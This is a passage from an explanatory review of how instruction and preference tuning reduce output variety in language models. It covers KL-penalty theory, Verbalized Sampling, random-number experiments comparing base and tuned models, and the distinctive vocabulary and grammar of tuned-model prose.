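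When answers have different rewards, tuning shifts the distribution. Suppose one answer has a base probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and all the others have a reward of 0. With β at 0.2, its weight is 0.01 × exp(5), or 1.48, and the others have a combined weight of 0.99. Its probability rises to 1.48/2.47, or about 0.60. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this increase requires only that raters prefer the answer to each alternative 73% of the time.

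Lambert gives an example of base model output that few raters would want. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline for internet gambling rules and a convention on plant varieties. Raters who prefer a short answer reward text that differs from the model's usual continuation.

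A shift need not reduce variety. If the rewarded 1% consists of a hundred different texts with equal rewards, they keep their relative shares and together now make up 60% of the output. The model would be less like its corpus but could be more varied within the new style. Under the formula, an answer with a base probability of exactly zero can never appear, because zero times any factor is zero.

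### Do raters favour familiar text?

The sharpening example depends on α being positive. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) set out to measure α in *Verbalized Sampling*. They call the preference for familiar text "typicality bias" and base the idea on psychological findings that people tend to prefer things they have encountered before and text that is easy to process.

Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to calculate how probable each answer was, and checked whether the more probable one got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a margin of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more probable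 than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. A second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

Zhang and colleagues also scored 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was more probable in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect was weakest for human judgements of summaries, at 51.6% to 56.4%. It was stronger in a dataset labelled by GPT-4, at 57.5% to 60.2%, so the pattern is not limited to human raters.

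This is good evidence that preferred answers tend to be more probable under a base model, but weaker evidence that raters are biased toward conventional text. The four additional datasets mostly lack separate ratings for correctness, so the less probable answers may contain more mistakes. HelpSteer's ratings deal with that problem, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a rater may prefer one for those reasons rather than because it is more conventional.

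The estimates also cannot go directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, whereas the exponent applies to the probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be 1.03, which is almost no sharpening. With β at 0.001, it would be about 3.85, more than in the worked example. Typicality bias of the measured size could therefore be negligible or severe, depending on the penalty.

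### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that even if a tuned model always gives its most likely response, changing the request can make that response more varied. For example, a model that gives the same stock joke whenever it is asked for one would give five different jokes when asked for five.

Their method, Verbalized Sampling, also has the model state probabilities. The prompt tells the model to generate five responses, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them either from the full distribution or from the tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10. A program can then pick among the responses using the stated probabilities.

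Zhang and colleagues prove that a response in this format could reproduce the base model's distribution. The proof assumes that the model states suitable probabilities, which real models may not do. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet named US states and gave a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to the frequencies of the states' names in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12). When asked directly for one state, the model answered California 95% of the time.

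The larger experiments used ten models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For each writing task, the researchers generated 30 outputs per prompt for 100 prompts and measured how different in meaning the outputs were, from 0% to 100%. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). In a further test, the researchers asked 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each.

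| Measure | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Variety of stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Variety of jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Human rating, poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Human rating, stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Human rating, jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Share of valid answers given | 10% | 64% | 67% |
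| KL divergence from corpus frequencies | 14.43 | 4.27 | 3.50 |

Verbalized Sampling produced writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. Having the model reason first raised the figures for poems and stories further, to 25.8% and 38.2%. On the 40 questions, the share of correct outputs fell slightly, from 100% to 96%.

Much of the improvement came from asking for a list. For jokes, a plain list accounted for 28.8 of the 32.5 percentage points gained. Asking for probabilities mattered more for stories, where human raters saw hardly any difference between the outputs of direct requests and those of a plain list.

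*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no advantage over asking for all the answers at once. After 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o had covered 89.8% of the possibilities when asked for all the answers and 68.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. After 1,000 answers, the figures were 94.1% and 92.0%. Llama 8B showed a similar pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on other kinds of task:

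- **Simulated people.** Models played people whom someone was asking to donate to charity. Verbalized Sampling brought the amounts closer to what real participants gave. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the human conversations, though the wording remained more complex than people's.
- **Training data.** Models wrote 1,000 mathematics questions for training other models. Average accuracy afterwards was 30.6% with questions from direct requests, 34.3% with a plain list and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling. Without this training it was 32.8%.
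- **Comparison with a base model.** After direct preference optimization, a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model kept 23.8% of its base model's variety in poems with direct requests and 66.8% with Verbalized Sampling.

The method uses more computation than generating a single answer and works better with larger models. Across its versions, variety increased 1.5 to 2 times as much for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller counterparts. The basic version somewhat reduced the quality of poems as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, especially for the smaller models.

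*Verbalized Sampling* says in its ICML 2026 abstract that typicality bias plays "a central role in mode collapse". The success of its prompt, which asks for a list of answers, shows that tuned models can still produce many answers they rarely give first. It doesn't establish that typicality bias has this central role, because asking for a list would help whatever had made the first answers so alike. In the Tülu 3 models, more variety was lost by the end of supervised fine-tuning than during the preference tuning that followed.

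### Does the penalty protect variety?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof that the KL penalty keeps a model from collapsing onto one answer. If the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal model, because the factor that reweights each answer, exp(R(y)/β), is never zero.

This guarantee is very weak. Suppose two answers have the same base probability, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.001. The better answer is then exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other, so in practice the model will never produce the worse answer, even though its probability is still positive.

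In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this example and describe 0.001 as a common setting. They argue that common settings make the optimum itself concentrated, so a model can lose variety because training worked as specified. More data or a better training algorithm would not prevent this.

In their second case, every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. Correct answers then keep the ratios they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. If "rain" and "snow" are correct and "hail" is wrong, base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 approach 0.625, 0.375 and 0 as β gets smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues count the preserved ratios as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But tuning has not narrowed the range of correct answers compared with the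 base model.

When two answers differ in both reward and base probability, β determines which one the tuned model prefers. In one simulation, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75, and a rarer one, which started out about 6.7 times less likely, had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two will be equally likely when β is 0.132, and the simulated model's preference did switch between β values of 0.15 and 0.10.

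### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(q‖p), which puts the tuned model first. Forward KL, KL(p‖q), puts the starting model first. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the standard labels, calling forward KL "mode-covering", because it penalises omissions most, and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Despite these labels, switching to forward KL would not necessarily preserve variety.

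GX-Chen and colleagues explain that this intuition comes from fitting a model that is too simple for its target. Suppose film ratings cluster around 1 and 6, and the model can only produce a single bell curve. Minimising forward KL puts a wide curve between the clusters, while minimising reverse KL, where the model is the first argument, can put a narrow curve on one of them. A model that can produce two humps would match the ratings under either objective.

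The intuition fails for another reason when the divergence is only a penalty on top of a reward. With a forward penalty, the best distribution is

q(y) = β p(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. This can be concentrated too. The table returns to the answer with a base probability of 1% and a reward of 1, against 0 for the rest, and shows its probability after tuning.

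| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 99% |

When β is 0.2 or above, the forward penalty allows the larger shift. When β is small, the forward penalty leaves more probability for the other answers. At β = 0.01 they still share 1%, compared with less than one part in 10^41 under the reverse penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version of the result for the forward penalty, showing that one strategy gets nearly all the probability once its reward advantage is large enough relative to β.

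The direction of the penalty matters, though not in the simple way the names suggest. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in several attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of training and concluded that choosing the right divergence is a powerful way to keep reasoning models diverse. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* tested a small model learning mathematics and found that reverse KL gave better results than forward KL, probably because forward KL kept more variety than the task needed.

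### When training misses the optimum

A real model may be unable to represent the best distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then pushes training toward a narrow substitute. Suppose the nearest varied model gives valid answers 98% of the time and has a divergence of 1 nat from the starting model. Another model repeats one valid answer every time and has a divergence of 5 nats. Subtracting β times the divergence from the validity rate gives scores of 0.98 − β and 1 − 5β. The repetitive model scores higher whenever β is below 0.005, because the penalty for its extra divergence is then smaller than its gain of two percentage points in validity.

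An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows how far training can depart from the formula. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which was more likely at the start.

The formula predicts that equal rewards preserve the initial ratio between the numbers, so no run that settled on 2 can have been at the optimum. A likely reason is that the model learns only from answers it samples, so a number that happens to come up more often also gets reinforced more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the pressure of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty "merely opposes". The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that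 rare successes count for more.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, gives good but unlikely answers a bonus that exactly offsets their lower base probability. At the new optimum, all answers above a chosen quality threshold are equally likely. When the task was to choose randomly between 1 and 2, many of the runs with MARA correctly produced the two numbers in nearly equal amounts. But equal shares would misrepresent most human writing, in which some good phrases are much more common than others.

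### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the base model gave both answers the same probability, tuning with β at 1 would produce A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.2, A's share would be 88%, and at 0.1 it would be 98%. If the base model already produced A 60% of the time, tuning with β at 1 would raise that to 69%, because it multiplies the base model's odds of A over B by the raters' odds.

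Xiao and colleagues called this preference collapse in 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the argument, tuning with a KL penalty tends to amplify common, majority-style responses even without typicality bias or errors in measuring the reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues objected in the same year that a single reward cannot represent diverse preferences. The comparisons above would look the same whether 60% of people always chose A or everyone chose A 60% of the time. A model that nearly always gives A would consistently disappoint the other 40% of people in the first case, but no one in the second.

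A single reward can also favour a compromise. Suppose half of readers love satirical verse and hate sentimental verse, and the other half feel the opposite. They score the kind they love 1 and the kind they hate −1, and everyone gives greeting-card verse 0.5. The average scores are then 0 for both satirical and sentimental verse and 0.5 for greeting-card verse. If the base model writes the three kinds 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, tuning on the averages with β at 0.2 raises greeting-card verse to 58%, although it is nobody's favourite. This compromise comes from averaging people's scores, though it resembles the popular idea that a model averages its training text.

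Skobelev and colleagues point out that the effects of typicality bias and disagreement among raters persist as more preference data of the same kind is added, unlike the errors in their supervised fine-tuning experiments.

### What measurement has to settle

Researchers who have both models' probabilities can test the formula by checking whether, for each answer, log(q(y)/p(y)) equals R(y)/β minus a constant. If tuning mainly sharpens the distribution, this log ratio should be highest for answers that the base model already favoured. If tuning mainly shifts the distribution, some of the largest values should belong to answers that the base model seldom gave.

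Theory also does not give the size of the effect, which depends on how large reward differences are relative to β and how close training gets to the optimum. In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, using two standard reinforcement learning methods. Variety in wording rose from 0.41 to about 0.50, while variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, but these changes were smaller than the margin of error.

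## Random numbers and other tests where the right spread is known

Researchers ask models for random numbers, coin flips and dice rolls because they can calculate the correct distribution and measure how far a model's answers depart from it. In a thousand rolls of a fair die, for example, each face should come up about a sixth of the time, whereas nobody knows exactly how varied a thousand essays on one subject should be.

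Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a model for a random whole number from 1 to 10, starting a new conversation each time so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. Each number should come up 10% of the time. A model that always answers 7 is at a total variation distance of 0.90 from the correct distribution.

Counting answers becomes imprecise when there are many options. After 200 draws from 1 to 100, even a perfect generator would appear about 0.27 away from uniform, because chance makes some numbers come up more often than others. With open models, researchers can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly.

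### Early reports about the number 97

In the November 2022 forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a researcher writing as janus asked several OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The tuned GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 was strongly biased toward 97. The untuned davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias toward 42. Apart from a shared bias toward 42 on some prompts, the two models' rankings of the numbers seemed unrelated. The tuned model's most likely number also changed with the wording, and a prompt that imitated a Python session calling a random number generator produced a fairly even spread.

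In the original post, janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but published a correction later that month, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. A comment there relays OpenAI's description of the training, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Those outputs came mostly from earlier tuned models, so text-davinci-002 could still have picked up behavior that RLHF had produced in one of them.

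In March 2023, Janus's former company, Conjecture, replied with *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The reply tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found no collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have more variety than the tuned ones. But the reply measured only the entropy of the next token, and a commenter objected that a model can vary its words and still reach the same outcome. The commenter cited an anecdote from the original post about a model that OpenAI had trained too heavily to produce positive text, whose stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt.

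This exchange rested on a handful of prompts, and outsiders knew little about how OpenAI had trained the models. Open models soon allowed a cleaner comparison. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, a base model, and Alpaca-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on example instructions and responses. They asked both models for random numbers between 0 and 1 and for sentences from a toy grammar with fixed probabilities. Instruction tuning increased the error, which suggests that a model can lose randomness without RLHF.

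### Exact probabilities from 15 pairs of models

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability of every possible answer instead of counting samples. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model would then stop. Without the stopping probability, the figure for 1 would include longer answers that begin with 1, such as 17.

The study compared 15 base models with their tuned versions, none larger than 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for a random integer from 1 to 30, where the distance from uniform cannot exceed 0.967. The favourite is the number with the highest probability.

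| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 12 | 14 |
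| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.276 | 0.645 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 17 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

All 15 tuned models were less uniform than their base models. The tuned Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 99.96%. Decoding settings contributed little to the result, since a top-p cut-off of 0.95 typically added only 0.035 to the distance.

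Only three of the fifteen tuned models had the same most likely number as their base model. Sharpening alone would have preserved the order of the numbers, so it cannot explain the change in the other twelve. But in some base models the top number was barely ahead. OLMo 2 gave 19 a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% under an even spread, so a small change could have put another number first. The change is clearer in Qwen3 1.7B, where the base model gave 17 a probability of 17.8%, but the tuned model gave it 0.04% and put 99.3% on 15.

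The results for shorter ranges look more like sharpening. The most common favourite among both base and tuned models was 3 for the range 1 to 5 and 7 for the range 1 to 10.

Base models already chose the first and last numbers of a range 30% to 60% as often as an average number in between, and tuned models almost never chose them. Base models used multiples of 10 about as often as they should, but tuned models mostly avoided them. For the range 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 50 among base models and 42 among tuned ones.

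Ansari cites surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. A model that imitated people should therefore favour 7 too, but much less strongly than some tuned models do. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o answered 7 in 97% of requests for a random number from 1 to 10, which is too narrow a spread to match either uniform sampling or human choices.

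Ansari mainly used one wording of the prompt. Ansari also gave the base models two worked examples and the tuned models a chat prompt, so the difference in format may account for part of the gap.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

The study that tested GPT-4o also gave models a target distribution in the prompt. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it answered B in all 200, so the instruction only changed which single answer it gave. Across six targets that called for a mix of answers, the most common answer made up 98.7% of the total on average.

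Survey questions produced similar repetition. The researchers had GPT-4o answer as a person described by six traits, including age, education and party, and asked 50 times for each of 100 combinations of person and question. In 57 combinations every answer was identical, and in 80 the most common answer came up more than 90% of the time. Each description stands for everyone who shares those traits, so the answers should vary more, even though one real person might be this consistent.

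A higher temperature doesn't solve the problem because the gaps between the model's logits are too large. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a gap of x between two of them makes one token e^x times as likely as the other. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85. GPT-4o's gap was 6.5 when the prompt gave no target and 14.75 when the prompt specified the 70/30 split, which made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. A temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allows, would halve the gap but still leave A about 1,600 times as likely. Across the targets, the gaps ranged from 3.75 to more than 16.

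Spelling out a sampling procedure didn't help much either. The researchers told GPT-4o to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if the number was 0.7 or less. The numbers it wrote were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A.

Yet GPT-4o could describe the targets accurately. When it listed 20 answers in one reply or wrote out the probabilities, its average distance from the target was about 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it gave each answer in a separate request. Verbalized Sampling, described in the previous section, relies on this ability, and so does asking a model to estimate a population's survey answers.

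However, the lists were not random draws. Ten lists for the same target had their items in nearly the same order, and for a fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. West and Potts (2025) found a related pattern in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* when they asked Llama 3.1 models for ten random numbers from 0 to 10. Ten fair draws contain about three repeats on average, and only about one set in 650 contains none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every tuned version most often produced none.

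Asking a model for a list of samples can also fail to produce the target distribution. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on a range of statistical distributions. When each sample was requested separately, ten of the models matched none of the distributions. When the models produced all their samples in one reply, the best model matched 40% of the distributions, but the median model matched 7%.

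### Scaling the tuning up and down

The July 2026 study of GPT-4o also compared three smaller base models with their tuned versions. Average distance from the targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models were also unreliable, and all three did badly on the two targets with five unequal options. Tuning helped in one of the 15 comparisons, where Llama's distance from a 70/30 target fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

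To separate the effect of tuning from that of the prompt, the researchers altered the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added a fraction of the difference, α, back to the base model:

weights = base + α × (tuned − base).

An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning. The prompt was the same throughout. In the table, "top answer" is the average probability of the most likely answer.

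| α | OLMo 2, distance | OLMo 2, top answer | Qwen2.5, distance | Qwen2.5, top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 40% | 0.198 | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 40% | 0.248 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 43% | 0.291 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 46% | 0.379 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.317 | 48% | 0.459 | 85% |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 55% | 0.519 | 95% |

This is strong evidence that the tuning causes the loss of randomness in these models, because nothing else changed, but it doesn't show which part of the tuning is responsible. The OLMo 2 tuning here was supervised fine-tuning alone, and the distance grew further in the released models after preference tuning (0.411) and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (0.442). More training does not always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 that its developers trained further on code, without instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's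 0.203.

Tuned models also differ widely in how much they narrow the spread. In 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always answered 47. GPT-5.4 answered 73 most often, but only 11% of the time, and gave 59 different numbers. A fair generator would give about 87.

Language can also affect the spread of a model's answers. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 chose fairly evenly among the integers from −10 to 10 in English but collapsed completely in Chinese. Most models generated four-digit PINs close to uniformly, so a model that fails one test of randomness may pass another.

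### Sharpening or shift?

Neither term fits all of these results. West and Potts found that 7 was already the most likely number from 0 to 10 in the base models and became much more likely after tuning, which is sharpening. In most of Ansari's results for 1 to 30, tuning changed which number was most likely, but the new favourite could be a number that the base model already gave about as often as it should. For example, tuning made 17 the favourite of Gemma 3 4B, whose base version gave it a probability of 3.1%, close to the 3.3% that an even spread would give.

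In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) propose an explanation for the new favourites. They gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models 15 random-choice tasks and started the answer in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally". The base models' distributions depended heavily on the opening, so one opening might produce a peak at 7 and another a peak at 1.

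After supervised fine-tuning, every opening led to almost the same distribution, which closely resembled one the base model had already produced with a particular opening. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallizing around a seed. Later tuning concentrated probability on the main answers in that seed distribution, raising their combined share to about 1.4 times its base level in OLMo 2 and 1.3 times in Tülu 3. This concentration did not occur for the range 1 to 500.

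Samanta and colleagues found the seed by searching the base model's distributions for the one closest to the fine-tuned model's, though they present it as a predictor of the tuned model's behaviour. They did much the same in a test across model families, looking for an OLMo 2 base distribution that matched the fine-tuned Tülu 3. A search through 100 varied candidates is likely to find a fairly good match even if the seed played no part in the tuning. To predict the tuned model's behaviour, they would have to pick the seed before seeing that model, and they list how to do this as an open question.

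Still, their results suggest how to reconcile the evidence. Ansari used a single base prompt, and the base model's most likely answer usually changed after tuning. With 100 openings, the base model had many different most likely answers, depending on the opening, and some were close to the tuned model's. Tuning may make a model respond to every opening as the base model responded to one of them. For any other opening, the distribution would seem to shift, even though the base model could already produce the new one. This would also explain why changing the temperature cannot turn one model into the other, since temperature does not change which token is most likely.

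### Games, writing and single answers

Predictability is a disadvantage in some games. West and Potts had models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. A player who chose at random would break even. Per 100 rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won, and its four tuned versions lost 21 to 50 more than they won. In a hiding game, random choices would win about 86% of rounds. The base model won 76%, and the tuned versions won 31% to 53%. These are worst-case results, because ordinary opponents cannot see a model's probabilities.

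A model that fails such tests may still write varied prose, because a number takes only one or two tokens and an essay takes hundreds. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 99% at each of 300 steps, the model would pick it at every step in only about 5% of its texts. The texts might still differ only in wording.

In the July 2026 study, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B did badly on four of the five target distributions, yet its answers varied widely when the researchers asked it 200 times to name the most important problem. The answers had an entropy of 4.81 nats, equivalent to about 120 equally common answers, compared with 1.95 nats, or about seven, for Qwen3-8B. The measure counts different wordings of the same problem as different answers, so it probably overstates the variety of Llama's opinions.

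A model's lack of randomness may not hurt someone who wants one good answer. As in the earlier weather example, always giving the most likely answer produces more correct answers than sampling. The tuned models in West and Potts's study did better than the base models on common benchmarks, where questions typically have a single correct answer. Tuned models can also be much better at following instructions. In Ansari's test, the base version of Gemma 3 1B replied with just a number in the requested range 34% of the time, while the tuned version almost always did.

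The user is worse off when the task calls for an arbitrary choice, such as breaking a tie or assigning people to groups. Ansari recommends passing the model a result from an external random number generator. Users may also struggle to get a different answer by asking again if a tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

For creative writing, whether tuning helps depends on what the user values. West and Potts had human judges compare four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two tuned versions, with five poems per model on each of four topics. The judges chose a base-model poem as the most original on all four topics and a tuned-model poem as the most pleasant on all four. When asked which poem they preferred, they chose a tuned-model poem on three topics. Their preferences correlated much more with pleasantness (0.34) than with originality (−0.08). The sample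 is small, but it suggests that users can prefer a tuned model's poems even when they are less original.

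## Comparing human, base-model and tuned-model writing

Longer texts have no known correct distribution, so researchers compare models with human writers. They often cut a human text in two, give the opening to both a base model and its tuned version, and compare the models' continuations with the original continuation. All three continuations have the same opening and genre, so differences between the base and tuned versions should come mainly from the tuning.

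Base and tuned models can't get quite the same input, however. A base model continues the text it is given, but Milička, Marklová and Cvrček found in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) that tuned models tend to analyse or summarise it. They had to tell the tuned models to continue in the same manner and style. Such an instruction can also affect the writing, so the method measures the effects of tuning and prompt together.

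### Overlap with existing human text

Anand, Singh and colleagues used this design in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), with 100 openings for each of five kinds of text. The base model usually got a short label, such as a line announcing a short story, followed by the opening. The tuned model got a request to write on the same topic and begin with the same words. Both models used the same decoding settings, and the researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one.

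They then searched for each continuation's wording in about 600 billion tokens of web pages, papers, books, news and forum posts, nearly all from before 2023. For a text of N words, let ℓᵢ be the length in words of the longest passage that starts at word i and appears verbatim in that collection. The overlap density is the average of these lengths:

ρ = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ.

If the collection contains a whole twelve-word sentence, the lengths run from 12 down to 1 and the density is 6.5. If it contains every three-word phrase in the sentence but nothing longer, the density is 2.75. A second measure, coverage, is the share of words in matching passages of at least ten words.

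| Kind of text | Density: human | Density: base | Density: tuned | Coverage: human | Coverage: base | Coverage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 | 65% | 38% | 24% |
| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 | 68% | 26% | 12% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| Student essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 | 52% | 13% | 8% |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 | 55% | 25% | 12% |

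Human text had the most overlap and tuned text the least in every row. This doesn't fit well with the idea that tuning just makes a model favour common text. Common phrases are the easiest to find in a large collection, so using more of them should have raised the overlap.

The human scores are too high because the collection includes some of the sources that the human texts came from, and a text in the collection matches from start to finish. The comparison between base and tuned models is more reliable, but a base model that recites a memorised article also scores well. For opinion pieces, which the collection covers less directly, tuning lowered the density by only 6%, and the order was less consistent from one text to the next. Some of the larger drops elsewhere may therefore reflect less recitation rather than a change of style.

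Anand and colleagues also ran the continuations through AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned outputs and 9.2% of the base outputs, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag tuned text more often than base text, and it was also more likely to flag human text by mistake.

For this test, the researchers discarded broken base outputs and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help select coherent ones. The 9.2% therefore applies to a base model's better outputs rather than its typical ones. Detectors also learn the style of known chatbots, so they can miss text that isn't much like human writing. Still, the large gap is strong evidence that tuning gives these models a recognisable style.

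### Grammar and favourite words

The detector results don't show what the style consists of. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The researchers then counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric that the linguist Douglas Biber had compiled to tell genres apart.

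The tuned models used present participial clauses (as in "Leaning on the rail, she waited") two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often as people did. The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates on these features. Larger models deviated from human writing in much the same ways as smaller ones.

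Base-model writing also differed from human writing. A classifier that could use combinations of features distinguished any one model's text from human text with a typical accuracy of 93% to 98%. A simpler classifier that only added up the evidence from separate features was about as accurate on the tuned models but only around 75% accurate on the base models. This suggests that base models use most features about as often as people do but combine them differently.

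The differences in vocabulary were larger. The table lists the words that three of the models overused most. The number in brackets is the model's rate of use divided by the human rate.

| GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, tuned | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|
| camaraderie (162) | unease (63) | bananas (31) |
| tapestry (155) | palpable (47) | paperback (30) |
| intricate (119) | continuation (29) | bam (26) |
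| underscore (107) | shoutout (28) | verona (25) |

"Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs. The base models' lists of overused words seem more accidental. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. The tuned Llama models' overuse of "continuation" is also partly accidental, since their outputs sometimes included a statement that a continuation of the text would follow.

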